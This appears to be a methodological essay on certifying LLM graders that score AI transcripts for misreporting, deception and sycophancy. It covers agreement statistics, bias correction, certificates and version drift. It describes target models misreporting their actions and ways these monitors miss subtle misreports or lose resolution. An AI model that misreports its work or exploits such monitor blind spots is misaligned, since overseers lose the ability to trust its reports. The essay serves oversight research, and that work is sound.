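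*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) shows why separate test transcripts matter. Its LLM graders scored agents' work on six dimensions, and their average agreement with humans (Krippendorff's alpha) fell from 0.73 on the development set to 0.67 on the test set. Agreement among the humans also fell, from 0.70 to 0.67, so some of the graders' decline may have occurred because the test transcripts were harder to score, rather than because the prompts had been fitted to the development set.

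### How well existing graders agree with humans

Several research groups have published agreement figures for graders of AI behaviour. The graders in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) check for violations of a rubric on undesirable behaviour. *Lies We Can See* (2026) studies deception by AI agents playing a social game, *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) studies how models respond when told to pursue profit, and *The Granularity Gap* (2026) studies sycophancy in Google's Gemini models.

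| Source | Sample | Kappa between humans | Kappa between grader and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 responses | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| *Lies We Can See* | 48 game logs | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| *The Profit Alignment Problem* | 100 responses | 0.68 | 0.71 and 0.81 |
| *The Granularity Gap* | 73 responses | 0.58 | 0.78 |

In the first two rows, the grader agrees with humans slightly less than they agree with each other. In the last row it appears to do much better, but there it was compared with the combined human ratings, which favours a grader.

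The figures for *The Profit Alignment Problem* concern whether a response was permissive. On the full set of codes, the grader, a panel of LLMs, had a kappa of 0.55 with one annotator and 0.82 with the other. A laboratory with only one human scorer could have got either result, and could not have known how much it depended on which scorer it chose.

Agreement can also depend on how much detail the score requires. In *The Granularity Gap*, the human kappa of 0.58 is for whether a response was sycophantic at all. When the humans rated how sycophantic it was on a scale from 1 to 5, their kappa was only 0.21. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.71 for three main annotators and concluded that the concept was well defined. On this evidence, a laboratory could try to certify a grader for detecting whether sycophancy is present, but it would have to rewrite the severity scale before trying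 to certify a grader for severity.

Two other evaluations show similar differences between items. The human annotators in *PsychoSafe* (2026) had kappas of 0.85 on whether a model refused a request and 0.89 on whether it referred the user to outside help, but only 0.20 on whether the response was psychologically well grounded. On that last item, the LLM grader scored 0.56 points higher than one annotator and 0.94 higher than the other. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for file reading and 0.37 for instruction following. Its kappas were just below zero for two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred in the sample.

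A grader that agrees well with humans may still disagree with other graders. The grader in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) had an F1 score of 0.92 for deceptive responses, after the researchers excluded responses that humans found unclear, but its kappa with three other LLMs ranged from 0.39 to 0.63. Using a different LLM as the grader would therefore change the reported deception rate.

Anthropic has also validated the grader in Bloom, one of its own evaluation tools (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A researcher specifies a behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios in which it might occur and measures how often and how severely it does. Anthropic presents Bloom as a complement to Petri, its tool for exploring a model's behaviour more broadly. Gupta and colleagues report that Bloom's scores correlate strongly with their own hand labels, and that Bloom reliably distinguishes ordinary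 models from models deliberately made to misbehave.

This is useful evidence that Bloom can rank models. But a grader that is consistently too severe can still produce a strong correlation, and models made to misbehave are probably easier to recognise than models with occasional faults. To certify Bloom's grader for a particular behaviour, a laboratory would need scores from people outside the development team and a table comparing human codes with the grader's. It would also need to draw its gold set from several rounds of generated scenarios, because Bloom can produce new ones on each run.

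## What a certificate covers and how to use the scores

ADOS-2 candidates must submit sessions from both groups of modules, so an examiner's qualification rests on evidence about toddlers as well as adults. A grader's certificate likewise covers only the items, kind of transcript and range of target models that the test sampled. Even within those limits, a certified grader makes errors, which bias the totals unless the laboratory corrects for them.

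### The limits of a pass

A grader with a good average can still do badly on a few items. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-line checklists. On the 180 answers with usable output, it got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. Five of the 130 different checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. The grader also erred almost entirely on the lenient side, accepting 10.4% of the claims that were absent from an answer and rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present.

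Accuracy also varies with the subject and the target model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two LLMs judge whether two target models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered exam questions correctly. Fiedler summarises each grader's accuracy with Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that is equally likely to flag a right answer as a wrong one has a J of 0.

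| Grader | Subject | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |

Testing Gemma 4 only on mathematics would not have shown that it could barely tell Gemma 3's right biology answers from the wrong ones.

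A certificate for misreporting in coding logs is no evidence of how well the grader scores misreporting in customer service chats, even though the rubric could be applied to both. Researchers often treat LLM graders as validated by earlier studies and use them on new tasks without testing them again, a habit that *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) criticises.

### What the certificate should record

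The certificate needs enough detail for someone else to reconstruct the grader and to see where its pass applies.

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact snapshot and dates of access |
| Prompt | Full text, including any examples |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning allowed, number of runs and the rule for combining them |
| Score extraction | Permitted codes, how a program reads the code from the output, and how it treats unusable output |
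| Rubric and gold set | Version of each, number of transcripts with each code, and human agreement on each item |
| Results | For each item, the pass mark, the result with its 95% interval, the table of human codes against grader codes, and the number of unusable outputs |
| Scope | Target families tested, type of task and length of transcript |
| History | Every model and prompt tried, including those that failed |
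| Issuer | Who held the gold-standard scores, who ran the grader, and their ties to its developer |
| End of validity | An expiry date and the events that end the certificate sooner |

A certificate should end if the model, prompt, settings, extraction rule or rubric changes in any way, if the gold set leaks, or if double-scoring shows that the grader has fallen below its pass mark.

The method used to extract scores from an LLM's output can determine whether a grader works at all. In one experiment in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026), a small LLM compared pairs of answers under two versions of the instructions. The program that read its verdicts accepted only bare JSON, a standard data format, but the LLM often wrapped its JSON in extra formatting. As a result, 188 of 306 outputs were unusable with one version, compared with 23 with the other. *JudgeMoE*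 (2026) recommends that even a minimal report give the score range, the extraction rule, and whether the scores come from the model's final answers or from its probabilities.

Unusable outputs can also change the result considerably. Haiku 4.5 gave unusable output for 30 of Zhu's original 210 answers. If each of these counted as wrong, its error rate would rise from 4.7% to 18.3%.

Recording the exact snapshot is difficult. Chehbouni and colleagues note that companies may update or withdraw proprietary models without notice. Usami and colleagues warn that the identifier a remote service returns does not prove which weights it ran. A laboratory that needs certainty can run an open-weight model on its own computers. Otherwise it has to trust the provider and rescore a small anchor set from time to time.

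The certificate should not rely on reliability statistics that need no human scores. Zhu calculated one of these, KR-20, which measures how consistently the lines of a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.522 for the grader's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free verdicts, so it did not reflect the grader's errors. In Zhu's simulations, a grader with the same error rate could have a KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

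### Existing cards and datasheets

Two published formats already cover parts of this certificate. Chehbouni and colleagues' LLJ Cards contain 45 questions about an evaluation. These cover the model version and date of access, the prompts tried during development, results broken down by group, and plans for maintaining or retiring the grader. They also include whether the concept should be evaluated at all, which a laboratory focused on statistics may overlook. But the cards are a form of disclosure, and no answer causes a grader to fail, so a user can answer all 45 questions honestly about a poor one.

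Usami and colleagues' "Judge Datasheet" requires experiments. It applies to graders that choose the better of two answers or call a tie, and it tests them on pairs built so that the correct verdict is known:

- **Dark current:** how often the grader prefers one of two identical or empty answers. The name comes from light sensors, which can register a current in complete darkness.
- **Positional preference:** how often it picks the answer in the same position after two equally good answers swap places.
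- **Stable preference for wording:** how often it prefers the same one of two equally good answers in both orders.
- **Sensitivity:** how often it picks the better answer when one meets between one and five more requirements than the other.

Llama 3.1 8B preferred one of two identical or empty answers 67% of the time. When two equally good answers differed only in wording, it always chose one, and in 97% of pairs it chose by position. Qwen 2.5 32B never preferred one of two identical or empty answers, and it chose by position in 8% of pairs. It detected a difference of a single requirement 94% of the time.

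The researchers then told Qwen 2.5 32B to call a tie unless the difference was substantial. Its false preferences disappeared, but it detected a single missing requirement only 50% of the time and otherwise called a tie. The stricter prompt had raised its threshold for preferring one answer without making it better at telling answers apart. A laboratory that tightens a certified grader's prompt to reduce false alarms should expect a similar loss of sensitivity, which is why changing the prompt ends the certificate.

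The datasheet contains no human scores, so it cannot replace a gold set. A grader could do well on it and still disagree with experts about what counts as a misreport. But its tests take few resources to run, and a laboratory could adapt them to single transcripts. It could submit transcripts in which the target model makes no statement about its actions, where any code other than the special one is an error. It could also take an honest report and make it increasingly false, claiming one extra test, then ten, then a whole test run that never took place. The results would show how large a misreport has to be before the grader notices it.

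### Correcting the totals

If a certified grader flags 20% of a target model's transcripts for misreporting, the true rate is probably not 20%. The grader misses some misreports and flags some honest transcripts, and these errors rarely cancel out.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists developed in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Let θ be the true rate, q<sub>1</sub> the sensitivity and q<sub>0</sub> the specificity. The share of transcripts that the grader flags, *p*, is made up of misreports it catches and honest transcripts it flags by mistake:

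**p = θq<sub>1</sub> + (1 − θ)(1 − q<sub>0</sub>)**

Collecting the terms with θ gives p = θ(q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>0</sub> − 1) + (1 − q<sub>0</sub>). Solving for θ gives the correction:

**θ = (p + q<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>0</sub> − 1)**

The earlier grader catches half of all misreports (50% sensitivity) and has a specificity of 94.4%. If it flags 20% of transcripts, the corrected misreport rate is 0.144 / 0.444, or about 32.5%.

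A grader that passes the certification test has the same problem to a lesser degree. The table compares the grader that catches half the misreports with one that just meets the suggested marks, catching 88 of 100 misreports and clearing 197 of 200 honest transcripts.

| True rate | Flagged by the grader that catches half | Flagged by the grader that just passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
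| 10% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 23.3% | 36.1% |

Both graders overstate the rate of misreporting when it is rare, because false alarms outnumber misses, and understate it when it is common. At a true rate of 10%, the grader that catches half of the misreporting happens to report the right total, even though half its flags are wrong. The correction fixes only the total and cannot identify which flagged transcripts are honest.

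The corrected rate is uncertain partly because the laboratory evaluated a limited number of transcripts, *n*, and partly because it estimated sensitivity and specificity from a limited gold set. If the gold set has m<sub>1</sub> transcripts with a misreport and m<sub>0</sub> without, the variance is approximately:

**Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q<sub>0</sub>(1 − q<sub>0</sub>)/m<sub>0</sub> + θ²q<sub>1</sub>(1 − q<sub>1</sub>)/m<sub>1</sub> ] / (q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>0</sub> − 1)²**

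The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues adjust it slightly for small samples. Suppose each grader flags 200 of 1,000 transcripts. The interval then runs from about 18% to 52% for the grader that catches half, and from about 18% to 25% for the grader that just passes, whose corrected rate is 21%.

Most of the first grader's uncertainty comes from having only 20 misreports in its gold set, so evaluating more transcripts would hardly reduce it. If the gold set of 200 had been split evenly between misreports and honest transcripts, the margin would have been about 12 percentage points instead of 17. A laboratory can add misreports to the gold set because the correction uses only sensitivity and specificity, which need not depend on how common misreports are. The added misreports must be as hard to detect as natural ones, however.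 If they are created by altering transcripts and are easier to detect, the measured sensitivity will be too high and the corrected rate too low.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whereas intervals calculated from the raw share of flags almost never did, except at a few true rates.

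For codes of 0, 1 and 2, the laboratory replaces sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the grader gives each code to transcripts with each human code. It then multiplies the grader's totals by the inverse of that table to correct them. In a simulation with six categories, graders who avoided the extremes put 312 items in a middle category that should have had 250. The correction brought the count down to about 265 but made the figures noisier.

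Some graders' scores cannot be corrected. If a grader gives a 2 whenever the correct code is 1 or 2, its totals do not show how many of its 2s should be 1s.

### When the target model is new

The correction assumes the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new transcripts as on the gold set. If specificity stays the same but sensitivity changes, the corrected rate equals the true rate times J on the new model, divided by J on the certificate.

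Suppose a grader certified with 88% sensitivity catches only 60% of a new model's misreports, perhaps because that model words them more subtly. If the new model's true rate is 20%, the grader flags 13.2% of its transcripts, and the corrected rate is 13.5%. A familiar model with the same true rate would get a corrected rate of 20%. The new model would look more honest only because the grader is worse at catching its misreports, and the confidence interval would not reflect this because it accounts only for sampling error.

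Correcting two models' scores with the same grader error rates can make a wrong comparison worse, as it did on Fiedler's biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw scores, with Mistral Large as the grader, put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3, so the wrong result looked statistically significant.

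Certification would have prevented much of this error. The correction magnifies any mismatch in error rates by 1/J, and Mistral Large's J was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers. A grader with sensitivity above 80% and specificity above 95% has a J of at least 0.75, which limits the magnification to about 1.3. Certification would not remove the mismatch itself, however. In mathematics, where the difference in J between the two target models was not statistically significant, the shared correction still produced a clear difference between models that were almost equally accurate.

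A laboratory should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately for each target family, and have humans score some transcripts from any new model before correcting that model's total. With 50 misreports from the new model, the laboratory could estimate a sensitivity of 88% to within about 9 points. If it can't collect that many, it should publish the raw rate and say that the grader is uncertified for that model.

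### The case against letting graders replace people

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, argues that human ratings should remain the quantity being estimated and that the LLM should only reduce how many are needed. Kim objects to the way researchers typically use validation, which is to collect some expert ratings, show that an LLM agrees with them, and then discard them and rely on the LLM alone. In a later version of their paper, Usami and colleagues warn that audits of graders "can also legitimize automation when mistaken for certification".

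Kim's alternative has two stages. The grader scores every transcript, and then humans score a sample chosen with known probabilities. In the simplest version, the estimate is:

**Grader's average over all transcripts + average of (human score − grader score) in the sample**

Suppose the grader flags misreports in 20% of 2,000 transcripts, and humans score a random 100 of the 2,000. If the humans find misreports in 24 of the 100 and the grader flagged 19, the grader's rate is 5 percentage points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 20% + 5%, or 25%. A poor grader makes the estimate less precise, but it stays valid because the sample measures the grader's average error on the transcripts under study.

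The number of human scores needed depends on R², the share of the variation in human scores that the grader's scores can predict. Let *T* be the number a study would need without a grader and *N* the number of transcripts the grader scores. Kim's condition for equal precision can be rearranged as:

**n = T(1 − R²) / (1 − R²T/N)**

In Kim's example, a study that would need 200 human scores without a grader has a grader with an R² of 0.70. If the grader scores 2,000 transcripts, the study needs 65 human scores. If it scores only 400, the study needs 93. The study always needs at least T(1 − R²) = 200 × 0.30 = 60 human scores, however many transcripts the grader scores.

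The same formula shows how much certification helps under this design. For yes/no scores, R² is the squared correlation between human and grader scores, which can be calculated from sensitivity, specificity and the true rate. Each row assumes that the grader scores 2,000 transcripts and that the study would need 200 human scores without the grader.

| Grader | True rate | R² | Human scores needed |
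|---|---|---|---|
| Just passes certification | 20% | 0.78 | 47 |
| Just passes certification | 2% | 0.47 | 112 |
| Catches half | 10% | 0.20 | 164 |

A better grader saves more human work, but it saves less when the behaviour is rare. A study of rare behaviour would also need a larger target sample size, because a random sample contains so few cases.

Humans can also concentrate on the transcripts where the grader is least reliable. Kim gives an example with 500 ratings of a kind the LLM predicts well (R² of 0.8) and 500 of a kind it predicts poorly (R² of 0.3). Matching 200 human ratings takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 102. In the cases Kim tested, the saving was at most about 13%.

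The method has its own weaknesses. Evaluators must estimate R² from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the main study will have too few human scores. Kim also assumes a single human rater whose scores are correct, and mostly considers single responses rather than long conversations. An enriched gold set cannot serve as the human sample, because the sample has to represent the transcripts being evaluated. The largest drawback is that people must score new transcripts in every evaluation, whereas with a certified grader they can reuse one gold set many times.

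Lee and colleagues' results suggest that human labels are often better used to score the test itself than to correct an LLM's scores. If an LLM's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, its corrected score is more precise than the same number of human labels used directly only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven LLMs they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

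Fiedler's biology comparison supports this. A method similar in form to Kim's, which used human labels for each target model, correctly ranked Gemma 3 ahead. But it estimated the lead at about 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8, so even this method was inaccurate with such poor graders.

A laboratory can use a certified grader alone to choose transcripts for human review or compare successive drafts of a model, since a moderate bias does little harm there. It should use the two-stage design when it publishes a misreporting rate or makes a comparison that could affect whether a model is released. This need not add much work, because a laboratory that double-scores a random sample of transcripts to check the grader can use the same scores to correct the total.

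### Who may certify a grader

Under the ADOS-2 rules, an examiner who qualified through a colleague may not certify anyone else, which keeps errors from accumulating as one examiner certifies the next. For the same reason, a certified LLM grader should not supply the gold-standard scores for another grader, even when human scoring is expensive.

Suppose the grader that barely passes certification scores 10,000 transcripts, 200 of which contain a misreport. It flags 176 of the misreports and 147 honest transcripts, 323 in all. If these scores became the gold standard, a new grader that made no errors would match only 176 of the 323 flags, so its measured sensitivity would be 54% and it would fail. A copy of the old grader would score 100%. To pass, each new grader would have to reproduce the errors of the one before, and LLMs that share training data may do so easily.

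A grader can still help find transcripts for a new gold set, as long as people score them without seeing its codes. They should also score a random sample of transcripts it did not flag. A gold set of only flagged transcripts would leave out every misreport the old grader missed, so a new grader could miss the same kinds of misreport without lowering its score.

No recognised authority issues certificates, so developers tend to validate their own graders, as Anthropic did with Bloom. The published formats do not change this, because the people who use a grader fill in the LLJ Cards themselves. A developer has reason to want its grader to pass, because a failure means more human scoring and perhaps withdrawing published results. The developer may also choose the rubric, the scorers and the pass mark.

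The ADOS-2 distinction between local and wider authority to certify would also suit LLM graders. A laboratory could certify a grader for its own development work, as long as the people who hold the gold-standard scores did not build the grader. A grader should need a certificate from another organisation if its results are meant to be compared with those of other laboratories or to persuade outsiders that a model is safe.

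That organisation would need to recruit and train its own human scorers, keep the gold set private, and have no financial interest in the grader or the target models. A university group or a public institute could do this for a widely used rubric. The issuer would send the developer the transcripts without their scores, receive the grader's codes and calculate the result itself. The developer could keep its model's weights secret but would have to let the issuer run the grader on some transcripts, to confirm that the codes came from the grader named on the certificate. The issuer should publish failures as well as passes. Otherwise, a developer could approach several issuers and publish only the best result, which would give it the same advantage as repeatedly trying prompts on a single gold set.

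## Keeping the certificate valid when the model changes

### Gradual drift and sudden replacement

Human examiners drift gradually. One who coded limited eye contact as a 2 in January might code it as a 1 by December, after a year of seeing more marked cases. Their scoring changes little from one session to the next, so colleagues who double-score one session in every five to ten have time to notice the drift and correct it through discussion.

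Scoring transcripts does not change an LLM with frozen weights, so its codes may vary between runs on the same transcript but do not drift over time. The greater danger is that the provider replaces the model with a new version, which may change every later score.

The move from the original ADOS to the ADOS-2 looks like a precedent for carrying a certificate over. UCSF let examiners keep their status and trusted them to study what had changed. But before using the new Toddler Module in research, examiners had to study its procedures, take a one-day course or work through a video package, and practise on several toddlers with qualified colleagues.

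Unlike that case, in which only the instrument changed, a provider's model update changes the rater and leaves the rubric the same. The closest human equivalent is a clinic that replaces a certified examiner with a new employee and keeps using the old certificate. UCSF would require the new employee to qualify, and a laboratory should require the same of a new model version, even if the version number changes only by a decimal.

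### How much a version change alters severity

*LLM Judges as Raters* measured how much LLM graders differ in severity and how a version change affects their severity. Twelve LLMs from four providers scored 2,377 student essays, three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, with total scores from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays that two trained people had also scored. The hypotheses were registered in advance.

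On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored on average 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it. The two averages differ by 219 points, more than a fifth of the scale, yet the correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

Trained people differ far less than LLMs do. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the gap between the highest and lowest LLM averages was 15% to 33% of it. Measured by standard deviation, which depends less on the most extreme graders, the LLMs' differences were still 8 to 15 times the humans'.

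The study compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays. A negative change in the table means the newer model scored more severely.

| Version change | Change in average score | Correlation with humans | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
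| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. They went in both directions, even within the Claude Sonnet line, so a laboratory cannot assume that newer versions are stricter. Correlation never fell, and a laboratory that checked only it would have considered Sonnet 4.6 a slight improvement on Sonnet 4.5, although the newer version scored the same essays 133 points lower.

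One registered hypothesis was that severity would change while weighted kappa stayed the same. It was wrong, because kappa also changed measurably in four of the five pairs. Tracking kappa can therefore reveal a version change, but not whether the new version is more severe or more lenient, or by how much.

Scoring a small anchor set with both versions answers those questions. With 20 anchor essays, a test on the paired differences had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions required about 100 essays.

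The LLMs all ran on one cloud platform, so some of the differences may come from the serving software rather than the models' weights. This matters little in practice to a laboratory that uses the same kind of service, since its scores change either way. The platform also withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from the researcher's account partway through the study, before the model had scored the English essays, so pinning a version does not guarantee continued access to it.

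### What calibration can repair

If a new version is consistently too severe, the simplest correction is to measure how far its scores differ from human scores on a set of essays and subtract the difference. The study tested this and two more flexible corrections, fitting each on 100 essays and testing it on others. The middle column of the table averages over all the LLMs. The last column shows the results of using Nova Lite, one of the most severe LLMs, to judge which essays reached a pass mark of 600.

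| Correction | Typical error, all LLMs | Nova Lite's wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 points | 56% wrongly failed, 1% wrongly passed |
| Subtract the average difference | 160 points | 10% wrongly failed, 16% wrongly passed |
| Fit a straight line | 154 points | 10% wrongly failed, 16% wrongly passed |
| Match the whole distribution of scores | 178 points | 14% wrongly failed, 14% wrongly passed |

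Ten essays were enough to get most of the benefit, reducing the typical error to 167 points. But even after the best correction, Nova Lite put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark.

Calibration stops helping because a grader's error has two parts:

**total error² = average difference² + remaining error²**

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the grader furthest from the human average, with an average difference of 189 points and a total error of 243. Correcting for its severity leaves an error of √(243² − 189²), or 153 points, the smallest of the twelve graders. Llama 3.3, the most lenient, had a total error of only 183 points, but correcting for its average difference still leaves 181, the largest of the twelve. A constant correction can't remove this remaining error because it comes from essays that the grader and the humans judge differently.

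Averaging a grader's scores over repeated runs doesn't remove the remaining error either. Most of the LLMs gave nearly the same score each time, so averaging made wrong scores more stable but no closer to the human scores.

Calibration works much better for comparisons between groups. Suppose a school grades one year group with Sonnet 4.5 and the next, equally able group with Sonnet 4.6. The second group will appear to have done 133 points worse. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removes this false decline on average, and a single calibration would give a difference within about 13 points of the correct one 95% of the time.

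Subtracting one number assumes that the grader is equally severe on good and bad work. On two of the four sets of English essays, the LLMs were more severe on strong essays than on weak ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Severity also depends on the rubric. When the LLMs gave the Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, some became more severe and others more lenient, by up to 0.8 standard deviations. A correction measured on one rubric should not be applied to another.

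For a grader of AI behaviour, calibration can correct a misreporting rate but not an individual code. If a new version scores 0.3 higher on average on a scale of 0, 1 and 2, a laboratory cannot correct a 1 by subtracting 0.3, because 0.7 is not a code on the scale. It would have to know which of the 1s should be 0s, and it cannot learn that from the average.

### Changes of origin, order and resolution

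Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separate three ways in which a new version can score differently. They write a grader's score for an object *x* as:

**s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)**

Here z(x) is the grader's assessment of *x* on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights *w* determine how much each criterion counts, *b* moves all the scores up or down, and *g* converts the result to the scoring scale. If only *b* changes, the objects keep their order. If *w* changes, some objects change rank. If *g* becomes nearly flat, different objects get the same score.

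On the misreporting item, a change of origin might mean the new version requires stronger evidence before it gives any code above 0. A change of order might mean it now treats omissions as worse than invented steps. A grader that has lost resolution might give nearly every transcript a 1.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on a fixed set of anchors. The laboratory checks for the problems in the order shown.

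| Change | Threshold on the anchors | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half of the scores are identical, or clean and flawed objects differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations | Withhold the new version |
| Order | The two versions agree on the ranking less than two runs of either version do | Rescore everything with the new version, or keep the old one |
| Origin | The versions disagree on more than 10% of decisions at the pass mark | Calibrate on the anchors |

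They developed the audit by comparing adjacent versions of three open-weight models, whose weights they could hold fixed. The models scored research proposals based on submissions to machine learning conferences. The 48 anchors were 12 clean proposals, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. They later applied the audit to two pairs of commercial models. The table gives rank agreement as Kendall's tau. The GPT figures come from the anchors, and the others from a larger pool.

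| Update | Change in average score | Agreement between versions | Agreement between two runs (old, new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, not significant | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.19 | 0.34, 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 SD stricter | 0.85 | 0.89, 0.92 |

The Mistral update was the worst, giving 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. Nothing else in its output looked wrong. It returned valid scores and wrote a different, specific explanation for each proposal, so a person who spot-checked the explanations would probably have approved it. When asked to list defects without scoring, it separated clean proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor had.

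The failure also depended on the wording of the rubric. A paraphrase with the same meaning restored some of the spread in Mistral 3.2's scores but hardly affected Mistral 3.1's. On a separate set of code reviews, Mistral 3.2 easily distinguished good code from bad. A new version can therefore fail with one prompt and work with another, so the laboratory has to test it with the exact prompt and kind of transcript the laboratory will use.

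A small average shift between model versions can hide larger shifts in opposite directions. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, so the differences largely cancelled in the average. Correcting the scores by the average shift of 0.11 would not have helped, and every correction Zhang and Yang tried on Gemma did worse than leaving the scores unchanged.

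They also tested whether the versions disagreed because one of them knew more. They gave both versions the same list of facts about each proposal, and the gap hardly changed. Irrelevant facts in the same format narrowed it at least as much. The examiners who moved to the ADOS-2 could update themselves by reading, but there is little sign that giving two model versions the same extra material will make them converge.

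Under the audit rule's threshold for order, all four updates in the table require rescoring, because the two versions always agreed less with each other than either did with itself. Zhang and Yang nevertheless describe the Qwen update as mainly a change of origin and prescribe calibration for the GPT one. When they applied the audit to the commercial models, they used only the thresholds for resolution and origin. The threshold for order also makes no allowance for chance, which could explain a difference as small as the one between 0.85 and 0.89 on 48 proposals.

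Results on the anchors also did not always predict the size of the problem. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 12.5% of decisions about the anchors but on 33% in the larger pool. Calibration reduced disagreement in the larger pool to 19%, which is still high. For Gemma, the average shift was larger on the anchors than in the pool.

A laboratory should therefore rescore after every version change and use the audit mainly to find versions it should not use at all. The share of identical scores is the better warning sign for this. When Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, the difference between clean and flawed proposals revealed Mistral's failure only about half the time, whereas its share of identical scores was 93%, far above the 50% threshold.

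### Newer models are not always better graders

Differences between versions have been just as large in more recent models. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 LLMs review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, before the conference made its decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers worth accepting, and Claude Opus 5.5 only 10%. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison.

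The rankings changed much less. The two Opus versions' rankings of another 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, but Opus 4.6 accepted 58% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 14%. Human reviewers gave accepting scores in about 30% of their reviews of those papers, so by that standard the older version was far too lenient and the newer one too strict.

Guo tried to fix this by telling both versions in the prompt that the conference accepts about 30% of papers and that they should rate accordingly. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of the main sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. A laboratory therefore cannot rely on correcting a grader's severity by telling it how often a behaviour occurs, and a grader that followed the instruction would be useless for measuring that rate.

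Some of the difference arises before the model chooses a score. Guo removed the scores from both versions' reviews and had each version rate the remaining text. Averaged over the two raters, the share of accepting scores was 35 percentage points lower for Opus 5.5's reviews than for Opus 4.6's. When the reviews were rewritten in neutral language, Opus 5.5's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for Opus 4.6's. Another LLM found that the papers' text supported most of the weaknesses in both sets of reviews. The newer version was mostly finding more to criticise, so changing the cut-off alone would not make the two versions equivalent.

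Guo also let each version accept its own top 30% of papers. The two Opus versions then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when they used their ratings. This method suits a conference with a fixed number of places, but it would be a serious mistake for a laboratory that measures misreporting, because every target model would appear to misreport in 30% of its transcripts.

None of this shows which version reviews better. Guo plans to compare the ratings with the conference's decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026. A newer grader may well be more accurate than the one it replaces, but the laboratory has to show that on its own task.

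Greater general ability is weak evidence that a new model will grade as reliably as the old one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether LLMs could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best LLM, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

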